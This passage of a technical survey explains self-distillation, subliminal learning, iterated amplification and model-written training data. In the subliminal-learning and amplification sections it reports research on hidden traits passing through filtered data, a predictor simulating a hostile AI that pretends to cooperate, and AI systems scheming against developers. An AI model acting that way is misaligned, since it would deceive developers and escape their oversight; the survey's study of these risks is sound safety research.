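But these weights work only because we know which pattern is the noise. Pareek and colleagues chose their weights using real labels held back from training. For a single round of self-distillation, the error is a quadratic function of $\xi$, so three trial fits are enough to find the best value. This version of self-distillation therefore depends on outside information from the held-back labels, as well as on the training labels.

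They proved that, with the best weights, repeated self-distillation can reduce excess error below that of a single round by a factor proportional to the number of input variables. This requires the truth to lie along one pattern and the patterns to differ in strength. If all the patterns are equally strong, self-distillation can't beat a well-tuned ridge regression. Results on real data were also mixed. On an air-quality data set, the test error was 2.01 for ridge regression, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two. On a household energy data set, self-distillation didn't help.

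### Predicting another view of the same image

Self-distillation can also work without labels. BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), which Grill and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, that is useful for later tasks such as classification. A program makes two distorted views of an image, for instance by cropping it and changing its brightness. The student network processes one view, and a small extra network called the predictor uses the result to predict the teacher's representation of the other view. The teacher is a running average of past students:

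$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1. SimSiam, a simpler method that followed, uses the current network as its own teacher, with a stop-gradient on the teacher's side.

In both methods, a network could make perfect predictions by giving every image the same representation. A toy version shows how training can avoid this. Let a view be a single number $x$, its representation $wx$ and the prediction $pwx$. The two views $x_1$ and $x_2$ share a part that comes from the image, with variance 1, and each has its own distortion, with variance 0.25. The loss is the average of

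$$(p\,w\,x_1 - w\,x_2)^2$$

which is zero if $w = 0$. Without a stop-gradient, the derivative with respect to $w$ is $2w$ times the average of $(p\,x_1 - x_2)^2$. That average is at least 0.45 for any $p$, so every small step shrinks $w$ and the representation collapses.

With a stop-gradient on $w\,x_2$, the two derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p} = 2w^2(1.25p-1), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w} = 2wp\,(1.25p-1)$$

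Both derivatives are zero at $p = 0.8$, which is the best factor for predicting one noisy view from the other. If $w$ and $p$ both start at 1 and the steps are small, both settle at 0.8, since $w$ stops shrinking once the predictor is right. Without a predictor, $p$ would stay at 1, the derivative for $w$ would be $0.5w$, and the representation would collapse despite the stop-gradient.

Experiments with SimSiam are consistent with this. The network learned good representations without the slowly moving teacher, but it needed the stop-gradient. It collapsed without the predictor, and its loss stayed high when the predictor was fixed at its random starting values. The toy model leaves out a great deal, including that the real methods compare only the directions of the representations. Collapse also remains possible in the toy model, because $w = 0$ is a fixed point with a perfect loss. Training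 avoids it because the updates don't lead there from a normal start.

The distortions, rather than the loss, determine much of what a good representation should contain, and people choose the distortions. If a program randomly changes the colours in each view, the network learns to give a red apple and a green apple similar representations. This helps with recognizing apples but hurts if the later task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. The distortions therefore supply outside information about which differences between images matter, even though nobody has labelled an image.

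### A teacher with extra material

A language model can teach itself better if it gets information as the teacher that it doesn't get as the student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several recent methods that work this way. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) gives the teacher a demonstration of the task, and On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) gives it a worked solution. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) gives it feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a program.

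*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes how OPSD works. The student receives only the problem and writes a solution. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, receives the problem and the reference solution but doesn't write a solution of its own. The program runs the student's text through both models and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token at each point. It then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

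If $s$ is the problem and the student's text so far, and $r$ is the extra material, the loss at that point is

$$\ell(s,r)=\sum_a q(a\mid s,r)\,\log\frac{q(a\mid s,r)}{p_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

where $q$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token $a$. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses this loss with a cap on each term of the sum. The gradient changes only the student.

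Suppose the student is working out 17 × 24 and has written "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 =". It gives 68 a probability of 40% and 78 a probability of 60%. The teacher, which has seen the solution, gives them 95% and 5%. Without the cap, the loss is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.40}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.60}\approx 0.70$$

and the update makes 68 more likely at exactly the point where the student was about to go wrong. A reward for the final answer wouldn't show where the mistake was.

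Without the extra material, the teacher would start out identical to the student. Their probabilities would match, so the loss would be zero and training would change nothing. The first correction therefore comes entirely from how the extra material changes the teacher's probabilities.

It is less clear how much of this effect comes from the facts in the material. Reading a tidy solution, even to a different problem, may lead a model to assign higher probability to tidy steps. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) points to experiments with altered references, which separate the effect of information about the problem from such general changes in the teacher's behaviour. A teacher that is given the answer also has little need to check or backtrack, so the student might learn to sound certain without having the solution that justified the certainty.

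SDFT is meant to teach a model new things without disturbing its existing skills. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to copy the exact wording of a demonstration, which may be very unlike anything it would write. In SDFT, the student trains on its own text, and the demonstration affects it only through the teacher's probabilities.

In SDPO, both the environment and the model contribute to the correction. Suppose the student's program loops once too often and crashes with the message "list index out of range". The environment supplies this message, but the teacher has to infer from it that the comparison `<=` should have been `<`. If the student gave `<=` a probability of 70% and the teacher, with the message in its context, gives it 20%, the update makes that token less likely. If the model couldn't interpret the message, its predictions would be no better as the teacher than as the student.

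The SDPO experiments fit this account. Adding an ordinary reward for success helped small models, but the benefit disappeared as models got larger and could presumably make better use of the feedback. Training collapsed unless the teacher was a slowly moving average of the student.

In principle, the extra material can come from the model itself. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* lists a variant that gives the teacher a solution chosen by majority vote. If the vote is wrong, the teacher will push the student toward the wrong answer at every token.

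### Where does the improvement come from?

The writer Gwern Branwen, discussing proposals to train language models on feedback from other language models, argued that self-distillation gives a model no new data about the world. The model trains only on what it can already produce by reasoning at greater length, and it learns to reach its best existing answer more quickly. He added that such gains had so far run out after two or three rounds, unlike those of game-playing programs, which keep exploring a game whose rules they can simulate exactly.

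The results of Mobahi and colleagues fit this well, since their gains came without new data and turned into losses after more rounds. But a model can still become more accurate without new data. In the ridge example, the second fit cut the error from 10 to 5.9 because the penalty happened to suit the problem. One reply to Gwern also pointed out that a limit on improvement need not be low if the model can recognize good answers more easily than it can produce them.

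His question is easier to answer for the methods that use extra material. OPSD learns from solutions, SDFT from demonstrations and SDPO from the results of running code. Each new problem can bring facts that the model didn't have, so his argument doesn't imply that these methods must stop after a few rounds. They are self-distillation only in the sense that the model converts the material into corrections for itself. His objection still applies to the majority-vote variant, and to any run that reuses the same few solutions after the student has learned them.

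### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn things from its teacher that nobody meant to teach it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more often than before. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurred mainly when the teacher and the student had the same starting weights.

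Their theorem covers an idealized case in which both models start from the same parameters $\theta_0$ and each takes one small gradient step. Suppose the teacher's step lowers a loss $L$, which measures how well it has picked up the trait:

$$\delta = -\eta_T\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix that says how those outputs change with the parameters. The student's outputs differ from the teacher's by about $J\delta$, so for a squared-error loss its step is about $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The effect of this step on $L$ is

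$$\Delta L \approx \nabla L(\theta_0)^{\top}\,\eta J^{\top}J\delta = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \le 0$$

To a first approximation, then, imitating the teacher can't move the student away from the trait, whatever the inputs. It leaves the trait unchanged only if the teacher's step didn't change the teacher's outputs on those inputs.

An example with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows why the starting weights matter. The model's answer to a task is $a+b$, and it also has an unrelated output, $a$. The teacher starts at (0, 0) and learns to answer 1 by moving to (0.5, 0.5). A student that also starts at (0, 0) and learns to match the teacher's unrelated output moves to (0.5, 0), so its answer rises from 0 to 0.5. A student that starts at (2, −2) also answers 0 at first, but it moves to (0.5, −2) to match the unrelated output, so its answer falls to −1.5.

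Real training takes many steps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee what happens after the first. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested multi-step training with a small network that had ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three spare ones. They trained the teacher on digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

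The student's updates were almost unrelated to those that training on digits would have produced. The cosine between them averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps, and this small alignment added up over training. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed toward better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

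How much transfers from teacher to student depends on what the student is trained on. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that more spare outputs improve the transfer, and that random noise works better than structured images. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that transfer weakens when the teacher has moved very far from the shared starting point. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match only the teachers' outputs on digits. Convolutional networks picked up essentially none of the confusion, while a narrow fully connected network confused the two at 41% of its teacher's rate.

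In language models, the effect seems to work through a more specific mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found in two open models that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity mostly in one direction, and that training a student on the numbers the teacher then writes shifts the student in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled this shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

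These experiments also show how little the theorem predicts about language models. It assumes plain gradient descent, which failed to transfer the trait when Blank and colleagues tried it. They needed an optimizer that scales each parameter's updates separately. The transfer also occurred only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights without changing the original weights. The theorem rules out a first-order push away from the trait, but it doesn't establish whether the push toward it will be large enough to notice.

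In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest with mid-sized LoRA adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. Subliminal learning therefore looks fragile, at least in small open models. But the LoRA explanation may not cover GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where Cloud and colleagues also found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

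Self-distillation usually meets the theorem's main condition, because the student often starts from its teacher's weights. Developers who remove every visibly bad answer from a model's output could therefore still pass on a bias when they train a copy on the rest. Kitkana and Arora's method for blocking the transfer requires labelled examples of the trait, which developers won't have for a bias they haven't noticed.

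## Iterated amplification: answers built from a person and copies of the model

On-Policy Self-Distillation makes a model a better teacher by showing it a worked solution. For many questions, nobody has a solution to show, and people may not even be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification as a way to build a better teacher for such questions. A person splits the question into parts, copies of the model answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly.

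One of the paper's examples is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A person's judgement may be poor, and it would take about ten years to see how a design turned out. With amplification, the person could ask copies of the model to compare the designs' costs and usefulness and to look for risks. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person then has to decide how much each consideration matters. No separate reward defines a good answer, so the model has to learn what counts as good from how the person splits questions and combines answers.

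### The training loop

Call the person $H$ and the model $X$. Christiano and colleagues write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person working with several copies of the model. Their system runs four processes at the same time:

1. The person receives a question and asks a subquestion, which a copy of $X$ answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person writes a final answer. The system records every step.
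2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these records to predict the person's subquestions and final answers.
3. $H'$ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the help of copies of $X$.
4. $X$ learns to predict those answers from the questions alone, by ordinary supervised learning.

The second model reduces the person's work because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer whole questions.

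At the start, $X$ answers at random, so the copies are no help. But the person can answer some questions alone, and $X$ learns those first. The person can then use these answers to work out slightly harder ones, which $X$ learns next. The targets change whenever $X$ improves. To steady them, Christiano and colleagues computed them with a running average of $X$ over about 1,000 batches, much as BYOL does with its teacher.

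The person and the copies can work together inefficiently, as long as their combined answer is somewhat better than one copy's answer. Any improvement gives $X$ something to learn.

### Adding eight numbers

Suppose a person is asked for the sum of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. The person can read a single number and add two numbers, but leaves longer lists to the model. So the person asks one copy of the model for the sum of the first four numbers and another for the sum of the last four, then adds the two answers.

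If $X$ learns every correct target perfectly, training goes like this:

| Round | Lists with correct targets | Answers |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Single numbers | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 |
| 2 | Two numbers | 4, 5, 14, 8 |
| 3 | Four numbers | 9, 22 |
| 4 | Eight numbers | 31 |

In the fourth round the person does only one addition, 9 + 22. After that, $X$ can answer 31 without splitting the list.

The model helps to make its own targets here, but the process isn't circular. The answer for eight numbers depends on the answers for four, which depend on the answers for two, which depend on single numbers that the person reads from the list. A fixed point $X^*$ has to satisfy

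$$X^*(\text{list}) = X^*(\text{left half}) + X^*(\text{right half}), \qquad X^*(n) = n$$

Only one model satisfies both equations. Suppose two models did but gave different totals for some lists, and take the shortest of those lists. It can't be a single number, because the second equation determines the total in that case. If it is longer, the models give the same totals for its two halves, which are shorter, and therefore for the whole list, which is a contradiction.

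The same argument works for any set of questions if each question has a size, every subquestion is smaller than the question it came from, and the person can answer the smallest questions without the model. These conditions guarantee that each question has a single answer, but not that it is correct. For example, a person who misreads the 9 as a 6 will train the model to answer 28.

At the fixed point, the model gives the answer the person would give after consulting copies of it. Each copy in turn gives the answer the person would give after consulting further copies, and so on, with no limit on the consultation. Alignment researchers call this process HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The sum of eight numbers needs only 15 questions, counting the original one, but an open-ended question could need any number. The trained model gives its answer directly, without carrying out this consultation,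 and may reach it by a completely different method.

### Questions that depend on themselves

Now suppose the question is "What number would the model give in answer to this question?" The person can't work this out alone, so they ask a copy of the model. If the copy answers 7, the person writes 7, and training teaches the model to give the answer it already gave. The same happens with 12 or any other number, just as training leaves any value unchanged in the looping state with no reward and no discount.

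Longer loops have the same defect. If question A leads the person to ask B, and B leads the person to ask A, the two answers can support each other even if neither is based on facts. Some loops also have no stable answer. If the person answers a yes-or-no question by asking a copy the same question and always reporting the opposite, a model that gives definite answers will change its answer every round.

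In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) define the answer of a model that calls itself only when every call eventually returns. Under this rule, the question about the model's own answer has no defined answer. Iterated amplification can hide this problem because the copies answer immediately instead of making further calls, so the person always gets a number back and training appears to work normally.

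### Five tasks with a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks for which they could compute the right answers. A hand-written program stood in for the person.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Requests to the program |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 63 times? | Ask where it is after half the shuffles, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
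| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition and ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing this one? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is one point from another in a network? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |
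| Wildcard search | What do the values of all codes matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0 add up to? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two answers | 10,000 |

A pattern with three wildcards matches eight codes, so the last task includes sums of eight numbers split into halves. The program got correct answers to basic questions, such as whether two points in the network were connected, directly from the data and never from the model.

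The comparison was the same kind of network trained by supervised learning on the correct answers. Both methods started with small problems and moved on to larger ones. Amplification solved all five tasks and needed modestly more training steps than supervised learning. It took about twice as much computation per question, because producing each target required calling both models several times.

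Amplification needed much less outside information than supervised learning. Supervised learning used tens of millions of questions with correct answers, while amplification needed the program to split questions and combine answers only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task. This is strong evidence that a network can learn from targets that change during training, without ever seeing the correct answers to the larger questions. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't evidence that people can split difficult questions well. They also chose questions whose subquestions were already likely to appear in training. In a realistic case, somebody would have to ensure that the model practised on every kind of subquestion the person might ask.

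The shortest-path task also breaks the rule that every subquestion must be smaller. To find the first step of a route, the program queries a copy for that same first step. It then gets a second candidate, from another copy or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. The random neighbours keep supplying alternatives, and the program can check for itself which points are connected, so a wrong answer doesn't simply confirm itself. Using only smaller subquestions is therefore enough to rule out circular answers, but not always necessary.

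### AlphaGo Zero as a form of amplification

Christiano had described AlphaGo Zero in similar terms in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The network's quick judgements about moves and winners correspond to $X$, and the tree search to the person working with the copies. Training moves the network toward a fixed point of the search, where the search can no longer improve it.

He hoped the same design could produce powerful systems that are aligned, meaning they try to do what people want. He argued that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't keep a system aligned. But if a system were already close enough to aligned, letting it think for longer might make it both smarter and more aligned.

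When *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* reappeared on the forum LessWrong in 2019, the commenter Charlie Steiner questioned the comparison. He wrote that tree search works because somebody eventually wins the game, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Training a model to predict a person who consults that same model seemed to him like a search for answers that reproduce themselves, with no guarantee that such answers exist or are good. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was, in a real sense, "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and said this was part of the reason for the experiments.

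Steiner then withdrew part of his objection. He had thought the "tree" was a search over outputs, but realized it was meant to be a task broken into parts, which made the analogy much closer. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, suggested that amplification is also grounded because the person eventually has no model to consult. Steiner accepted this for the collection of training data, but he still saw a difference because a simulated game has a winner however badly both sides play.

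The remaining difference matters most at the start of training. A game between two random players gives weak evidence about the opening position, whereas random answers for the two halves of a sum give no evidence about the total. The model therefore has to answer small questions correctly before amplification can teach it anything about large ones. Correct answers then spread from questions the person can answer on their own to larger ones, much as they spread back from the empty pile in the stone game.

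Another commenter, Ofer, thought the hardest problem was training $X$ safely on the combined answers, since the person's good intentions might not carry over to the network. He also thought that methods for making this step safe could put such systems far behind others. He gave only a 30% chance that a developer could build an aligned system this way in no more than ten times the time needed for an unrestricted one.

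### A predictor that foresees its own training

In the experiments, $X$ had no prior training. A large language model has already learned to predict text, and a very capable one might be able to predict how its own amplification training will end. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers this possibility. It proposes using such models to predict what trustworthy people would write, which amplification makes harder because training a model on its own outputs makes it more likely to predict AI systems, including itself, instead of people.

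They think this could still be harmless. If the model correctly predicts the result of amplification, it only reaches the same answer sooner. In the example of adding eight numbers, it might give the correct sum, 31, in the first round. An incorrect prediction of 40 wouldn't last, even if the model also predicted 15 and 25 for the two halves, because the person still reads the single numbers and the corrections move up one level per round.

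This reassurance fails if the model predicts something other than the result of the training. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might predict a hostile superintelligence that is pretending to take part in the process. If the model did this even once, later models predicting the result would have to account for the hostile system, which could corrupt every round that followed.

Early predictions could also change the result if people sometimes split questions badly. If every subquestion is strictly smaller than the question it came from, there is in theory only one fixed point, whatever the early models predict. But suppose a person is asked whether a city should build its northern or southern line first, finds the two equally good, and asks the model which one the process will end up recommending. The person then recommends whichever line the model predicts, so either prediction would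 come true.

Training also stops after a limited number of rounds. If it stopped after three rounds in the sum example, it would not yet have corrected a wrong prediction for all eight numbers. The outcome then depends on how the early models select among self-fulfilling predictions. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model might select whichever one makes the world easiest to predict, which could be very unsafe.

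### How errors grow with depth

Even if there is only one fixed point, a real model will learn each level imperfectly, and its mistakes on small questions will end up in the targets for larger ones. Let the depth $d$ be the number of times a question has to be split before the person can settle the parts, and let $E_d$ be the chance that the model gets such a question wrong. Suppose each answer uses two answers from the level below, and each level introduces a new error with probability at most $e$. The new error could come from the person's work or from the model's failure to learn the target. An answer can then be wrong only if one of its two parts is wrong or a new error has occurred:

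$$E_0 \le e, \qquad E_d \le 2E_{d-1} + e$$

The bound is therefore $e$ at depth 0, then $3e$, $7e$ and $15e$. In general,

$$E_d \le (2^{d+1}-1)\,e$$

The number in brackets is the number of questions in the whole tree. For eight numbers, the depth is 3 and the tree has 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 questions. If $e$ is 0.1%, the bound grows as follows:

| Depth | Questions in the tree | Bound on the error |
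|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 63 | 6.3% |
| 8 | 511 | 51.1% |
| 10 | 2,047 | 204.7% |

A probability can't exceed 100%, so at depth 10 the bound gives no information. Even so, if the errors were independent and any one of them spoiled the result, the final answer would be right about 13% of the time. Small errors also matter less in many questions than in sums. For example, a small mistake in a maintenance estimate may not change which transport design is better.

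Christiano and colleagues saw mild growth of this kind. In the permutation task, the largest problems needed five halvings. At each depth, the combined answers were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers one level down, because a correct answer required several correct parts. The model was always less accurate than the combined answers it was learning to imitate.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a similar bound for reasoning in a sequence of steps. Keeping the chance of error at each step below $\delta/L$ is enough to keep the overall chance of failure over $L$ steps below $\delta$, even if the errors aren't independent. For example, an error rate of about 0.0005% per step would guarantee a 99% chance of success over 2,047 steps.

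### What checking and voting change

Making each step more accurate doesn't extend the safe depth by much. The bound roughly doubles with each level, so halving $e$ allows about one more level. A check that removes nine out of ten new errors allows about three more.

It helps much more to check the complete answer at every level, because this also catches errors from the levels below. Suppose the check misses a fraction $m$ of wrong answers and the person corrects the rest. Then

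$$E_d \le m\,(2E_{d-1}+e)$$

If $m$ is less than a half, the bound no longer grows without limit. With $m=0.1$ and $e=0.1\%$, the error stays below 0.0125% at any depth. Such a check is easy for a problem like factoring, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a transport plan.

When no direct check is available, the person can repeat each step and take a majority vote. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of error and the mistakes are independent, a majority of three attempts is wrong about 0.0003% of the time, which lowers the bound at depth 10 to 0.6%. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that all the copies tend to make.

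In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed that voting can prevent errors throughout a very long task when mistakes seldom coincide. They used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between three pegs one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time and sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. The system made every move correctly.

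If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, requiring a lead of $k$ votes makes the chosen answer for a single step right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With $p=99.9\%$ and $k=3$, a step goes wrong about once in a billion, so a million steps have about a 0.1% chance of containing an error. Without voting, a model that accurate would almost certainly fail within the first 10,000 steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

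To keep mistakes from coinciding, Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in these. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The puzzle also suited the method unusually well. The prompt explained the winning strategy, it was clear what counted as one step, and the model got nearly every step right even before voting. The model wasn't trained on the results, so the experiment tests error correction but not the full amplification loop.

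### Splitting tasks with language models

Recent experiments on less tidy tasks have given worse results. In a Recursive Language Model, the model writes code to look through a long text stored outside it and calls itself on pieces of that text. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested what happens when those calls can make further calls. One test required the model to find a phrase hidden in a long text. The other, OOLONG, required it to classify and count almost every entry in a long list.

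| Model and test | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek v3.2, hidden phrase | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, hidden phrase | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The second level never helped. In one failure, DeepSeek had to find the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text. It instead listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. The average time for the hidden-phrase test also rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

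These results are only suggestive, because Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions. The drop from 42.1 to 33.7 amounts to less than two questions. DeepSeek's score of zero is misleading, because in an early run it found the answers but gave them in the wrong format.

Training a model to call itself seems to help. Yang and colleagues trained a small network to judge positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board by calling itself on the positions that could follow. It reproduced the correct search in full for 91.8% of new positions, compared with 73.4% for a network that wrote out the search as one continuous text. On searches longer than any in training, the recursive network's figure fell to 38.5% and the other network's to 1.0%. An exact solver supplied the training targets, so these networks didn't have to learn from their own earlier answers.

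*OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far mistakes spread through a series of AI agents that pass work along. As the series grew from three stages to seven, the average reach of hidden mistakes, such as plausible wrong answers, rose from 0.93 to 4.67. Software tool failures didn't spread at all, presumably because the next agent could see that something had gone wrong.

Information can also get lost without anyone making a false statement. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) studied records of AI research agents and found that when a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn only 57% of the time. Allowing also for misunderstood instructions, the paper estimates that two layers of agents preserve 54% of the findings a single agent would keep, and three layers preserve 29%. These estimates assume that every layer loses as much as that search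 step, and the agent may have been right to ignore some of the results. But extra layers also reduce how much the top agent has to read, so errors have fewer chances to get into its working record. With 1,000 findings and three layers, it reads 10 summaries instead of 1,000 items.

Bad splitting can ruin a whole class of questions, although the error bound treats it as a small, occasional error. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI system divided up the questions and people answered some of the parts. On one set of 12 questions, this method got only one right, while the AI alone scored 33.3%. The question it got right was an organic chemistry problem already laid out as a sequence of steps. For logic puzzles, the AI translated each person's statement into formal logic with complete confidence but never included the step of solving the puzzle, so more accurate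 answers to its subquestions wouldn't have helped.

A judge can avoid working through a large tree by examining only the disputed part of an answer. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that models criticize an answer, then criticize the criticism, and so on, which follows a single line of argument. If each question splits into two, a tree of depth 10 contains 2,047 questions, but one line from top to bottom contains only 11. However, a judge who follows only that line has to trust the critics to find the part that is wrong.

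For amplification to work on research or policy, people must be able to judge the parts of a question more reliably than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the question of whether a new AI system is safe to use. One subquestion could be how relevant a particular experiment is to whether the system is scheming against its developers. Experts may disagree about this as much as about the original question, and misjudging it could undermine any safety case that relies on the experiment. The paper leaves open how often the parts of a question in alignment research are easier to judge than the whole.

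## Text prediction on a corpus that fills with model output

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token of recorded text. The text supplies the targets. If the corpus (the collection of training text) contains "The capital of France is Paris", then "Paris" is the target after "is", whatever the model predicted. Researchers using iterated amplification deliberately put a model's answers into its own targets, but model output can also enter pretraining targets by accident, because much of the corpus comes from the web, some of which earlier models wrote.

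### An archive, a changing web and a web that models write

An archive is a collection of text that a developer downloads once and never changes. Its training signal is strictly independent of the model, because nothing the model does can alter the text.

The web would change even if no model ever wrote for it. At the start of 2024, the correct way to finish "The British prime minister is" was "Rishi Sunak", and a year later it was "Keir Starmer". A model trained on the older pages is out of date, but the training signal is still independent of the model, because the model had no part in the election that changed the target.

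The signal becomes circular when models write part of the corpus. If a model writes an article that gives the wrong date for a bridge and somebody publishes it, that mistake becomes a target for the next model that trains on the article. This loop is slower than the one in majority voting, because the text stays fixed during a training run and new model output enters only when developers collect text for the next model.

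### What an ageing model loses

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse an old model predicts newer text. They took English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and sorted them into 114 monthly sets from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models of up to three billion parameters on one month after another and tested each month's model on held-out pages from other months. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Because some months are harder to predict than others, they compared every score with that of a single model trained on all the months.

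The table shows how much worse the simplest version did on later months than on the month it had just trained on. The later months came about three years after that month on average. The percentages are calculated from the paper's figures for its three-billion-parameter model.

| Test pages | Change in relative perplexity on later months |
|---|---:|
| General web pages | +17% |
| News sites | +11% |
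| Wikipedia | +4% |
| Documentation for PyTorch, a programming library | +19% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | −2% |

Most of these months came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so machine-written text can explain little of this decline. Older models lost nothing on mathematics, which hardly changes, whereas PyTorch appeared only in 2016 and has changed quickly since.

Training on new pages alone also made the models worse at predicting old ones. Their perplexity on earlier months was about 9% above the reference model's. When Li and colleagues used older crawls for half of each month's training, the gap shrank to less than 1%. With a suitable learning-rate schedule, this came close to matching retraining from scratch every two years, and it used 2.6 times less computation. But training on old pages also preserves outdated information, and it made the models worse at predicting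 the PyTorch documentation.

### How sampling loses variety

The effect of machine-written text is easiest to calculate in an extreme case, where each model trains only on text from the previous one. Start with a model that is just a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. It generates $n$ numbers, and the next model is the bell curve that fits them by maximum likelihood, meaning the curve under which those numbers are most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean $\bar x$:

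$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. Their average squared distance from the true mean is $\sigma^2$ in expectation, and $\bar x$ itself misses the true mean by an expected squared distance of $\sigma^2/n$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb E[\hat\sigma^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)\sigma^2$$

With 100 numbers, each round therefore keeps 99% of the variance on average. After 100 rounds, an average of $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$ is left. A few runs that keep much more raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. The centre of the curve also shifts at random, because each new curve is centred on the mean of a random sample.

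Words can disappear in a similar way. If a word has a probability of 0.001, the chance that 1,000 independently drawn words don't include it is $0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%$. A model that estimates probabilities by counting then gives the word a probability of zero, so no later sample can contain it. A word that appears in the first sample can still disappear in a later round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten.

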